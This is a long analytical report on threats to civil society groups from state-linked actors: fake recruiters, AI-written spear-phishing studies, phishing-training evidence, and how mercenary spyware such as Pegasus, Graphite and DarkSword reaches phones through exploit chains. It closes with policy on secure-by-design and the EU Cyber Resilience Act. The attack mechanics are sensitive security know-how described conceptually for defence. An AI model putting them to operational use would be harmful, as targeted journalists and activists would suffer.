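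Wes Bryant, whom CNN interviewed, used to work in a Pentagon office that tried to reduce civilian deaths in military operations. After he left the government, a supposed Malaysian think tank called MRDA approached him, according to Outlook India's account of the investigation. He accepted $1,200 for a report on how the Trump administration might handle a security agreement with Australia and Britain, and used only public information. The recruiter then pressed him to improve it, which he took as a request for more sensitive material. Citizen Lab thinks MRDA is probably connected to China but has found no conclusive digital evidence of a link to its government. A contact offered another interviewee, the consultant Andres Loretdemola, up to $1,000 for research on Russia, but seemed more interested in his connections at Washington think tanks.

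Recruiters also approach people who already work with those in power. The New York Times article reproduced in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes how a man calling himself Chris Chen offered an aide $10,000 or more for a phone call every other week. The aide told his bosses and, with his colleagues' knowledge, pretended to be interested. Chen promised $2,000 in advance and asked a question that would have sounded normal at any policy conference, which was what the United States would do if China tightened its controls on rare-earth minerals again ("do you guys have a plan B?"). The committee concluded that Chen was probably a Chinese intelligence officer or contractor.

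This method was used in at least one proven case. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, set up a fake consultancy in 2018 and advertised jobs. The Justice Department said 90% of the CVs he received came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. Yeo admitted in court that he had worked for Chinese intelligence, and the judge gave him a 14-month prison sentence.

People who have just lost a government job may be easier to recruit because they need income and no longer have a security office to ask about a strange offer. In March 2025 Reuters reported on four suspicious recruitment firms that Lesser said were part of a network aimed at former officials and AI researchers. One of their advertisements showed more than 200 applications, according to Business Standard's *Shadowy China network trying to lure fired US govt workers, shows research*. Reuters could not establish whether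 the firms had ties to the Chinese government or had recruited any former officials. Holden Triplett, a former counterintelligence director at the National Security Council, told CNN that the government could run background checks on companies for former employees considering job offers. This would address the problem more directly than telling them to be careful, because Triplett also said that people who avoid sharing classified material can still reveal useful details without realising it.

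### Can AI write spear-phishing as well as people can?

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) found that language models could match human experts at writing targeted phishing emails. The experiment divided 101 participants into four groups and measured how many clicked a link. Of those sent generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts wrote for each recipient, and also 54% for emails from an automated tool that researched each person online and wrote the message. When a human helped the tool, the rate was 56%. The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of participants.

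Each group had only about 25 people, so the identical scores could hide a considerable difference in either direction. The gap between generic and personal emails is too large to dismiss because of the small groups. The study is therefore good evidence that automated personal emails work far better than generic ones, and weaker evidence that they work as well as an expert's. It measured clicks, and a click alone does not give an attacker a password. It also did not test the long exchanges that Velvet Chollima uses.

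*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 112 participants, found that emails written by GPT-4 got 30% to 44% of recipients to click, against 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules about what makes a message persuasive. The two studies had different participants and emails, so they don't measure progress precisely, but they suggest that AI closed most of the gap in about a year. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so it would be unwise to assume that a person spent any time writing a well-written, well-informed email.

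### Does staff training reduce failures?

CISA and its partners advise civil society groups to train their staff about phishing, but they cite no evidence that training works. The best test so far found very little benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training, or none, when they fell for a message. On average, trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees had completed the annual security course and whether they failed.

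Part of the explanation is that people spent a minute or less on the training page in most cases. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for a later message, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. The content of the message mattered far more. Under 2% fell for a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% fell for a supposed change to the holiday policy.

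An earlier study at a large company, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), reached a similar conclusion. It followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more likely to click again. Giving employees a button to report suspicious emails was more useful, because their reports helped the company detect new campaigns quickly and they kept reporting throughout the study.

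Both studies tested mass emails to ordinary employees, so they are weak evidence of how a trained dissident or diplomat would respond to a patient impostor. They are still a strong reason not to make a charity's security depend on nobody ever clicking. Training is more likely to help if it teaches a few specific actions, such as calling a known number before opening an unexpected file, and tells people where to report an approach. Reporting is especially important with false job offers, which often reach people through private accounts that an employer's filters don't cover; the House committee, for example, learned about Chris Chen only because its aide told someone.

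## How spyware reaches a phone and what it can do

The most advanced spyware can infect a phone through a message that the owner never opens, whereas social engineering usually fails if the target does nothing. The spyware's operator can then read the owner's conversations, track their location and switch on the microphone.

### Mercenary spyware and other kinds

Mercenary spyware is surveillance software that private companies develop and sell to governments, including some that could not build it themselves. The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, from the Intellexa consortium. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial spyware, according to Cisco's research arm, Talos.

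Some states build their own spyware. CERT-FR's *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, names China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates as countries where state services, or contractors who work only for the state, develop tools for attacking phones. The 2024 guide from CISA and its partners is therefore too narrow in calling spyware "a commercial tool". It also lists "Pegasus and Intellexa" as examples of spyware, but Intellexa is the maker of the spyware Predator.

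According to CERT-FR, some states buy spyware even though they have their own, because a purchased tool makes an operation harder to trace. Finding Pegasus on a phone, for example, doesn't by itself show which of NSO's customers used it.

Criminals write phone malware too, but they want money and seldom care whose phone they infect. Their programs typically copy banking passwords or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Spies sometimes use these tools. CERT-FR reports that in 2024 attackers used two criminal programs against people who appeared to be Ukrainian military personnel, a usual target of groups aligned with Russia.

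Stalkerware is a tracking app that someone close to the victim, often an abusive partner, installs to follow their location and read their messages. Sellers tend to market it as parental control software. The installer usually needs physical access to the phone, so a person who fears a partner has to worry about who knows their passcode rather than about attackers in another country, as an exile would. The security company Kaspersky estimated that nearly 31,000 people may have been targets in 2023. Stalkerware also exposes its victims to strangers. In February 2025, three such apps leaked data on millions of people, including messages and photos.

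### Four routes onto a phone

The simplest route is a disguised app. CISA and its partners describe how Earth Empusa, a group they tie to the Chinese state, set up websites that looked like Android app stores and offered a keyboard, a prayer app and a dictionary for Uyghur users. The apps contained malware that collected locations, call records and text messages, and could use the camera and microphone. Official app stores are safer, but attackers sometimes get past their checks. In 2022, an update to an app in Google's store delivered malware to its users, a year after the app's release.

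Attackers can also send a link to a web page that contains an exploit. In 2023, a fake Twitter account replied to posts by EU representatives and other figures interested in the issue of illegal fishing, and attached links that could infect their phones. CERT-FR counts twelve targets.

An attacker can use a compromised website, often called a watering hole, to infect phones without contacting the targets. The attacker hacks a site the targets already visit, such as a news site, and adds a hidden script, so opening the site may be enough to infect a phone. Internet providers can help attackers do much the same thing. In 2020, ANSSI observed a government customer of NSO redirecting people in its own country to malicious copies of legitimate sites, with the active help of a national provider.

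A zero-click attack works because phones process incoming messages and calls before showing anything to the owner. In 2019, attackers used a flaw in how WhatsApp handled calls to put Pegasus on iPhones and Android phones. Zero-click flaws are hard to find, and CERT-FR says some companies and states prefer easier methods that the victim still can't detect.

A state that can detain the target may not need any of these routes. The security company Lookout found spyware called BouldSpy on at least 300 phones in Iran, most of them first infected near police stations or border crossings. Lookout inferred that officers had probably confiscated the phones and installed the spyware by hand.

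### From the first flaw to the owner's messages

Phones run each app in a sandbox, a closed area that keeps it from reading other apps' data. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the browser therefore gains access only to the browser. To get further, attackers use an exploit chain, a series of exploits in which each one makes the next possible.

The attacker usually begins by checking the phone's model and software version to select the right exploits. The first exploit runs the attacker's code inside an app, such as the browser or a messaging app. A second breaks out of the app's sandbox, and further exploits may take control of the operating system itself. The attacker can then install the spyware, which collects data and sends it to a server. Every exploit in the chain has to work, so fixing one flaw can stop the attack until the attacker finds a replacement.

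Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a ready-made set of exploits that uses six flaws to take over an iPhone. One program that attackers installed with DarkSword copied the owner's iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram data, contacts, saved passwords, location history, health records and hidden photos, then stopped. Another stayed active and could take screenshots and record through the microphone.

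Spyware that controls a phone can read end-to-end encrypted messages, because the phone has already decrypted them. This also exposes the people who write to the victim, however well they protect their own phones.

Many infections leave little trace. CERT-FR says the most advanced spyware often runs only in the phone's memory and disappears when the phone restarts, although the attacker can infect the phone again. Recent versions of Pegasus have hidden their communications inside iMessage traffic. Two of the programs that attackers installed with DarkSword delete crash reports, which could otherwise reveal a failed exploit. An examination that finds no spyware is therefore only weak evidence that the phone was never infected.

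ANSSI has handled several such cases in three years, involving senior officials and executives of companies in strategic sectors. In most of them, the attackers targeted the victim's personal phone, which an employer's security team may never see.

### Graphite on two journalists' iPhones

On 29 April 2025 Apple warned some iPhone users that advanced spyware had targeted them. Two of them let Citizen Lab examine their phones: Ciro Pellegrino, who reports for the Italian news site Fanpage.it, and a prominent European journalist who asked to remain anonymous. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (2025) presents the results as the first forensic confirmation on iPhones of Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon.

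*Graphite Spyware Was Used to Infect iPhones of European Journalists, Researchers Confirm* (Truță, 2025) dates the infections of two journalists' iPhones to January and early February. The spyware got in through a zero-click flaw in iMessage that Apple later fixed. Both phones were fully up to date and had contacted the same spyware server, according to *Paragon Graphite Spyware used a zero-day exploit to hack at least two* (Paganini, 2025). Citizen Lab had high confidence that the spyware was Graphite. The shared server suggests that one customer targeted both journalists, but it does not identify that customer.

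In a third case, WhatsApp told Francesco Cancellato, an editor at Fanpage.it, in January 2025 that someone had targeted him with Graphite. Citizen Lab examined his Android phone but could not confirm an infection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms*. The attack may have failed, or the evidence may have disappeared.

According to CERT-FR, an Italian parliamentary report published on 5 June 2025 established that Italy's intelligence services used Graphite against two members of Mediterranea Saving Humans, an Italian NGO. That finding does not settle who spied on the journalists. In a statement that Paganini quotes, Paragon said it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against a journalist in breach of Italian law and its contract.

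Pellegrino and the anonymous journalist could hardly have prevented the infections by being more careful, since they had installed their updates and the attack did not require them to tap anything. Apple's warning came almost three months after the attacks began, by which time an operator could have copied most of what was on the phones.

### The campaign linked to APT29

A campaign that became public in November 2026 was much less selective. The French security company Sekoia began investigating in mid-October after finding a malicious script on the website of a Ukrainian gas producer. It traced the script to other hacked sites, including those of an American chemical industry association and a Czech far-right movement.

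The attackers also reached visitors through Plerdy, a Ukrainian company whose tracking script runs on thousands of websites. Between 27 August and 3 September they replaced that script with a malicious version, exposing hundreds of sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices* (2026). Sites using Plerdy included those of army units, special forces and drone makers.

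The attackers also created lookalike addresses that displayed real websites with the script added. One copied the site of the Raffles hotel in London, which is close to the Ministry of Defence and Downing Street. Sekoia thinks the copy may have been meant for diplomatic delegations, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026). The company could not tell whether the attackers generally wanted particular visitors or planned to infect as many phones as possible and sort the data later. It has not said how many phones they infected.

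The script checked each visitor's device and delivered exploits for it. On Android phones, one flaw let the attackers run code inside Chrome, and a second, in Qualcomm's graphics software, let them escape the sandbox. They could then copy Chrome's saved passwords, browsing history and cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in to websites. An attacker with a stolen cookie may be able to enter an account without the password. The attackers also stole cookies from iPhones running iOS 16.7, and used exploits from DarkSword to steal almost everything from those running iOS 18.5.

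Sekoia attributes the campaign to APT29, or at least a subgroup of it, with moderate to high confidence. Security researchers widely link APT29 to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Mediasat's *Hackers hijacked Ukraine's Plerdy tracker to target phones* (2026) gives two grounds for the attribution. One hacked site still contained traces of a 2025 APT29 operation, and Google saw similarities with the group's earlier attack through Mongolian government websites. Both grounds are reasonable but depend on earlier attributions being right. Russia routinely denies such operations, and no court has tested this attribution.

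All the flaws the campaign used already had fixes. Google had repaired the Chrome flaw in March 2026, and Android's August 2025 security bulletin had included the fix for the graphics software, a year before the attackers took over Plerdy's script. The campaign could only infect phones that lacked these fixes, either because their owners had delayed an update or because the phones were older and no longer received one.

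### Who exploits zero-days

Infecting a fully updated phone like Pellegrino's requires a zero-day. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Fifteen of those exploited in 2025 were in phone operating systems, up from nine in 2024.

Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that spyware makers definitely or probably accounted for 18 of the 42. Google firmly attributed 15 to spyware makers and 12 to state hacking groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026). This was the first time since Google began counting that it had attributed more to spyware makers than to state groups. Among state groups, those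 linked to China remained the most active.

The spyware makers' lead over state groups is narrow, and Google could not attribute more than half of the flaws. The count also measures flaws, not attacks or victims. An attack on a modern phone may need to chain three or more flaws, so a single attack can add several to a spyware maker's total. State groups concentrate more on office network equipment. The spyware makers' customers are governments, so the ranking does not mean that private companies now spy more than governments.

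### How Coruna and DarkSword spread

Exploits from a spyware maker sometimes spread beyond its customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracks an iPhone exploit kit through three very different users in one year. DarkSword spread similarly.

| When | Kit | Who used it | Whom they targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Coruna | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Selected individuals |
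| Summer 2025 | Coruna | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| Late 2025 | Coruna | UNC6691, criminals operating from China | Visitors to fake finance websites |
| November 2025 | DarkSword | UNC6748, an uncategorised group | People in Saudi Arabia, through a fake Snapchat page |
| November 2025 and January 2026 | DarkSword | Users linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware maker | People in Turkey and Malaysia |
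| December 2025 to March 2026 | DarkSword | UNC6353 | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| Reported November 2026 | DarkSword | A group that Sekoia links to APT29 | Visitors to hacked and copied websites |

These attributions come from Google and Sekoia, and courts have not tested them.

The Coruna exploit kit contained 23 exploits for iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. By the time criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency, owners could have blocked it by updating their phones. Google does not know how the kit changed hands but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

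Other attackers sometimes use the same exploits as spyware makers. In 2015 a hacktivist leaked more than 400 gigabytes of data from the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team, and other groups soon used the zero-days it contained. In *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, Lecigne linked the Mongolian campaign of 2023 and 2024 to the Russian group APT29 with moderate confidence. The campaign appeared to use the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO. Google told The Record that it did not know how APT29 had obtained the exploits or whether Intellexa or NSO had knowingly sold them. CERT-FR suggests that the group might have recovered them from an infected phone or bought them from a broker who also supplied the spyware makers.

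A buyer doesn't need the skill of the people who wrote the exploits. UNC6748's version of DarkSword sometimes sent the wrong exploit for the phone's software, which suggests that its operators did not fully understand the tool. They were still able to install spyware that records conversations.

### Does AI make spyware cheaper?

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published an argument in May 2026 that AI will widen access to spyware. According to this argument, the difficulty of finding zero-days has limited the spyware market, but AI can find and exploit flaws with less time, money and expertise. Existing spyware makers would therefore produce more, new ones would enter the market, and less skilled groups would be able to run the tools.

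Few companies can find the flaws needed for a zero-click attack on an iPhone, and NSO reportedly kept several exploits in reserve in case Apple fixed one. But this scarcity protects only people with updated phones, since the criminals who used Coruna and the group that hijacked Plerdy did not need any new flaws.

For the second premise, the Atlantic Council cites a Google report from that month on the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, which would have let them bypass two-factor authentication. The case shows that attackers can already use AI to find flaws, but bypassing a sign-in check is much easier than building an exploit chain that controls an iPhone. The case therefore supports the general claim better than the specific one about phones, though AI models have improved so quickly that this difference may not last.

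The Atlantic Council also treats the spread of Coruna and DarkSword as evidence that automation is bringing these tools to new users, but the evidence for AI's role is thin, and resale explains the spread of both kits well enough without it. Google noticed comments that a language model may have written, but they were in the Chinese criminals' program for stealing cryptocurrency, not in the exploits, whose notes were in fluent English. AI may have helped the criminals adapt a kit that someone else had built. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also mentions evidence of AI-assisted design in DarkSword, but that would not show that a model discovered the flaws it exploits.

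Cheaper exploits also might not enrich spyware makers. The Atlantic Council concedes that states might build their own tools if doing so became easy, which would reduce demand for mercenary spyware. The people targeted would still be under surveillance.

Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and fix flaws in their own products first. Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up both attackers and defenders in 2026. Software makers have some advantages, since they have the source code and can break a whole chain of exploits by fixing one flaw. Better defences also seem to be making attacks harder. Some attackers now need longer chains to control a phone, and browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. Google adds that attackers may simply have become better at hiding browser attacks.

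However, a fix helps only once it reaches the phone. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and Google has seen the time between disclosure and widespread exploitation shrink. If AI shortens that time further, people who wait a month to update will be in more danger, even if software makers find more flaws than attackers do. AI is likely to help people whose phones update promptly and hurt those who can't afford a phone that still receives updates.

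### Attempts to limit the trade

Court rulings have most clearly affected one company, NSO. WhatsApp sued it in US federal court in 2019, after the attacks that used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature. The court found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. That October, the judge reduced the damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO, which says its products help governments fight terrorism and serious crime, appealed. The ban probably matters more than the money, because a company that sells access to phones loses a lot if it can't attack one of the most widely used apps. But the ban binds only NSO, and other companies sell similar tools, including Paragon, whose spyware WhatsApp had warned Cancellato about nine months earlier.

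The United States has barred its agencies from using certain spyware, restricted exports and, in 2024, imposed sanctions on people and companies in the Intellexa consortium. Despite these measures, Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still exploiting zero-days, and it warned several hundred accounts that Predator had allegedly targeted them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). Google's evidence does not rule out that sanctions may have raised Intellexa's costs or deterred some customers.

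France and Britain began diplomatic consultations on the trade in hacking tools in November 2023 and formally launched them in London the following February as the Pall Mall Process. The process has produced a code of practice for states. According to CERT-FR, the code calls for more sharing of threat information and recommends changes to the laws on selling and using hacking tools. The code is voluntary, so governments face no penalty for ignoring it. It is also not meant to ban the trade, because many of the participating states want to keep buying these tools for police and intelligence work.

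The spyware trade had not visibly shrunk by late 2026. Spyware makers led Google's count for 2025, and Sekoia suspects that one of them developed DarkSword, which attackers were still using this autumn. Measures against known companies also can't stop exploits that have already been resold. A software update would have stopped the criminals who bought or copied Coruna, even though sanctions on Intellexa or rulings against NSO would not have.

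## What governments ask of software makers

A software maker can protect people who have never heard of Coruna or APT29, for instance by installing updates on their phones automatically. Secure by Design is the principle that software makers, rather than their customers, should be mainly responsible for security. The United States and its partners have mostly asked companies to follow it voluntarily, while the European Union has begun to require it by law.

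### The requests in the 2024 guidance

In their 2024 guide, CISA and its partners list ten steps for civil society organisations and five for software makers. They also urge software makers to sign CISA's Secure by Design pledge. Some of the steps for organisations are hard to follow without IT support, which the agencies say these groups lack. For example, the agencies advise them to write security controls and continuous monitoring into their contracts with service providers, but a three-person newsroom has neither the lawyers nor the bargaining power to do that. The steps for software makers would help such a newsroom without giving it more to do.

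| Request to software makers | What it hinders | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate whole classes of flaw | Running an exploit on a device | Stolen passwords and false job offers |
| Turn on multifactor authentication by default | Signing in with a stolen password | Codes that victims hand over, stolen cookies, spyware |
| Provide logs at no extra charge and alert customers to suspicious activity | Staying in an account or network unnoticed | The break-in itself |
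| Show prominent warnings about unsafe settings, suspicious behaviour and malware downloads | Getting a target to install a harmful file or app | Zero-click attacks, and targets who dismiss the warning |
| Describe the security programme in financial reports | No step directly | Every step |

Nothing on the list hinders an attacker's research, because a software maker can't remove a speaker's name from a conference page. Signing the pledge doesn't stop attacks unless the company then changes its products.

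The agencies could ask software makers for stronger multifactor authentication. They tell charities to use phishing-resistant sign-in, such as passkeys and security keys, but ask makers only for some form of multifactor authentication, and even codes sent by text message would qualify.

Logs are records of events such as sign-ins and changes to settings. They could reveal the forwarding rules that Velvet Chollima leaves in its victims' email accounts, but only if somebody reads the logs, so the alerts are more useful to a group without IT staff. Alerts help most when the software can recognise something as harmful, and are less likely to appear when attackers use legitimate tools, as TA415 did. The request about financial reports might get the attention of executives and investors, but its effect on attackers is indirect at best.

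### Memory safety

A class of flaw is a type of programming mistake that turns up in many products. Memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program reads or writes a device's memory, are the most common class that software makers and researchers disclose, according to CISA. They are even more prominent among the flaws that attackers exploit, according to SecurityBrief US's account of a 2026 CISA review.

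A messaging app might reserve space for a contact's name of up to 20 characters and then receive a name of 200. If the programmer forgot to check the length, an app written in C or C++ may write the other 180 characters over whatever comes next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory could include the address of the instructions the phone will run next. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can then make the phone run the attacker's code. In a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, the program normally checks the length itself and stops before it writes outside the space, so the app may crash but the attacker doesn't get control.

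The best figures on what these languages achieve come from Google's Android team. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual industry share is about 70%, and Android's was higher than that in 2019. Google reduced its share mainly by writing new code in safer languages while leaving much of the old code in place.

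A falling share could also mean that other flaws had increased, so the rate per line of code is more informative. Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Google has found one potential flaw in roughly five million lines of Rust. An estimate based on one flaw is unreliable, and there has been less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if Google had missed four others, the rate would still be a thousandth of that for C and C++.

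That one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-handling component. It was in a section of code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks. Such sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google fixed the flaw before release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it puts off-limits areas around larger blocks of memory, so an overflow causes a crash. Apple has built a different kind of memory protection into the hardware of recent iPhones.

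None of this shows that fewer Android users were hacked. Attackers exploited more zero-days in phone operating systems, including the iPhone's, in 2025 than in 2024. Phones also contain code from other companies, and the attackers in the campaign linked to APT29 escaped Android's sandbox through Qualcomm's graphics software. Safer languages make one large class of flaw rare in new code, but attackers can still exploit other kinds of flaw, as well as flaws in old code and other companies' components.

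### Who should carry the burden?

The case for asking more of makers has three premises:

1. The people whom states target often lack the time and expertise to protect themselves.
2. A maker can fix a flaw once for everyone who uses the product.
3. Whoever is best placed to prevent a harm should carry the main responsibility for preventing it.

If all three hold, makers should carry most of the burden.

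CISA and its partners support the first premise by arguing that products worsen the problem of low security capacity when they require "specific, sometimes onerous" steps from customers. The premise holds for most charities and exiles, but less so for an engineer whose employer has a security team.

The CISA review, which covers the US fiscal years 2024 and 2025, provides good evidence for the second premise. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among the 25 worst nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types would have met MITRE's 2007 standard for "unforgivable" flaws, which are well documented, obvious and trivial to exploit. A maker who eliminates such a type also removes flaws that nobody has found yet.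 The premise is weaker for products already in use, since a fix does nothing for a phone that no longer receives updates.

The third premise is a moral claim, which its supporters state in two ways. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) places responsibility on those "best positioned to prevent harm". Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA’s Secure by Design pledge* reports that the White House's 2023 strategy aimed to shift the burden to the makers most able to bear it. Microsoft fits both descriptions, but a volunteer who maintains a free program used by thousands of charities may be the best person to fix a flaw and still be unable to pay for the work. The argument is therefore strongest for large companies that sell their software.

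Zabierek and Lord compare software with cars, as does CISA. Cars became safer once people blamed deaths on their design as well as on drivers. The comparison is fair for careless mistakes but less helpful for spying, because a state, unlike an icy road, looks for ways around protections.

Strict defaults, such as a compulsory second login step, can also lock vulnerable users out of their accounts. Someone who loses the phone they use to prove their identity may lose the account too, and an exile may have left that phone behind or have a number that belongs to an operator in the country they fled. Little research exists on how often this happens. *SoK* (2024), a review of work on secure defaults, found few empirical studies and concluded that assumptions about human behaviour particularly needed testing. Makers can reduce the problem by letting people register a second device and offering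 a safe way to recover an account.

Others object to the cost, which makers can pass on to every customer, including those no state will ever target. Rewriting a large C or C++ program can take years, as Help Net Security points out, and storing free logs costs money. But customers already pay for insecure software through break-ins and emergency repairs, and prevention may be cheaper than it looks. Vander Stoep reports that changes written in Rust spend about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and that Google has to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The same teams wrote much of the code in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though Google may use the languages for different tasks. These savings apply to new code, not to rewrites. The better argument for free logs is fairness, because wealthy customers would help pay for a protection that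 charities need and can't buy.

No default will stop an attacker with enough money and a zero-day. Ciro Pellegrino's iPhone was fully updated when Graphite infected it. Software makers therefore have good reason not to promise complete protection, but preventable flaws are still worth fixing. The CISA review found that most compromises came from criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws, not from states with zero-days. High-risk users are not typical victims, but the group that hijacked Plerdy's script also relied on known flaws. Better defaults would leave such groups with fewer easy targets and make states spend more to target a particular person.

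Zabierek and Lord argue that AI makes the shift more urgent. AI models are finding defects that have been in software for years, and the usual response is to tell customers to update faster, but Zabierek and Lord think customers can't keep up. Automatic updates help, though only with flaws that makers learn about before attackers do.

### What became of the pledge

CISA launched the pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies. There were 248 by that autumn, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) gives the number as 367 in July 2026. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* sets seven goals, which signers promise to work towards in good faith for a year:

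- more use of multifactor authentication
- fewer default passwords, meaning ones that every copy of a product shares
- fewer flaws of one or more whole classes
- more customers installing security updates
- a public policy that lets researchers test products and report flaws without fear of being sued
- complete and timely public records of flaws
- better evidence for customers who need to investigate a break-in

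The pledge covers only enterprise software, which is sold to organisations, though signers may choose to include consumer products and physical devices. This is a serious limit for high-risk users, whom attackers often reach through personal phones and messaging apps. A version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* with 267 names included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Okta, but not Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which owns WhatsApp. It did include Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Many signers are security companies, and Resilient Cyber's *A Digital Scouts Honor* notes that these companies stand to gain if other software makers buy their products to meet the pledge's goals.

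Some signers of the pledge made substantial changes. In The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, then a senior technical adviser at CISA, pointed to Microsoft's wider use of multifactor authentication and Fortinet's new requirement that customers receive automatic updates. Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, said it would block sign-in by password alone by November 2025. Small organisations need these changes most because they get them without having to ask. How much the pledge contributed is less clear. Cable said only that it helped companies make incremental improvements faster, and companies have other reasons to fix weak passwords.

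The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA states that it neither enforces nor verifies it. Six months after the launch, Cable knew of about 15 reports that showed concrete progress. In mid-2025 CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies, when about 300 had signed. The list probably missed some reports, but most signers had apparently given CISA nothing to list. Cable had said CISA would not remove signers that failed to report, so that customers could see who had not followed through. CISA also planned to find a civil society organisation to give an independent view, but its progress page links only to the companies' own accounts. A charity choosing a supplier can therefore disregard the signature and ask what the company has changed.

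The programme has lost its leaders. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the initiative, announced their resignations in April 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA's executive director, Bridget Bean, said that the agency's approach would evolve but that its commitment to the principles was "steadfast" (TechRadar, *CISA loses two more cyber pros in resignations*). CISA has kept the pledge open and still gives advice under the same name. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) describes a July 2026 guide on working with researchers who report flaws. In November 2026 Zabierek and Lord founded a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, which plans to measure the state of software security and press for better incentives. Companies' progress under the pledge would be an obvious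 thing for it to measure first.

### Binding rules in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes many of these requests compulsory. It covers software and hardware on the EU market that connect to another device or a network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Its scope is much broader than the pledge's and includes consumer products such as phones. Friedrich explains in *CRA reporting requirement from September 2026* that companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million.

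The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties apply in two stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives them 24 hours from learning of the problem to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month. The remaining duties, including security assessments of new products, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026).

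The reporting duty is the part that matters now, but it helps high-risk users only indirectly. A maker that learns of a zero-day like the one used against Pellegrino must tell the authorities within a day. Skadden suggests this may put more pressure on the maker to fix the flaw. The deadline runs from when the maker learns of the attack, which could be months after the first infection. Through early reports, governments also learn of flaws that may not have a fix yet, and at least one EU government, Italy's, has used spyware itself.

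Older devices will benefit least. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the later duties unless the maker substantially modifies them. Makers must report exploited flaws even in products they no longer support, such as some old phones, but their duty to deal with those flaws ends when support does.

It is too early to measure the Act's effect on security, but some companies changed their behaviour before it applied. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined the 40 companies in Germany's main share index. Half of them gave researchers a way to report flaws in 2023, and 37 did by January 2025. The approaching rules are a plausible cause of the increase. The study does not show whether the companies act on the reports they receive. Smaller makers may be far less prepared. A 2026 survey cited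 in Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) found that 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

Britain's narrower law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, targets default passwords in smart devices, according to ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*. CISA's pledge has a similar goal for enterprise software, but a company that misses it faces no penalty.

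### Protection by default or by choice

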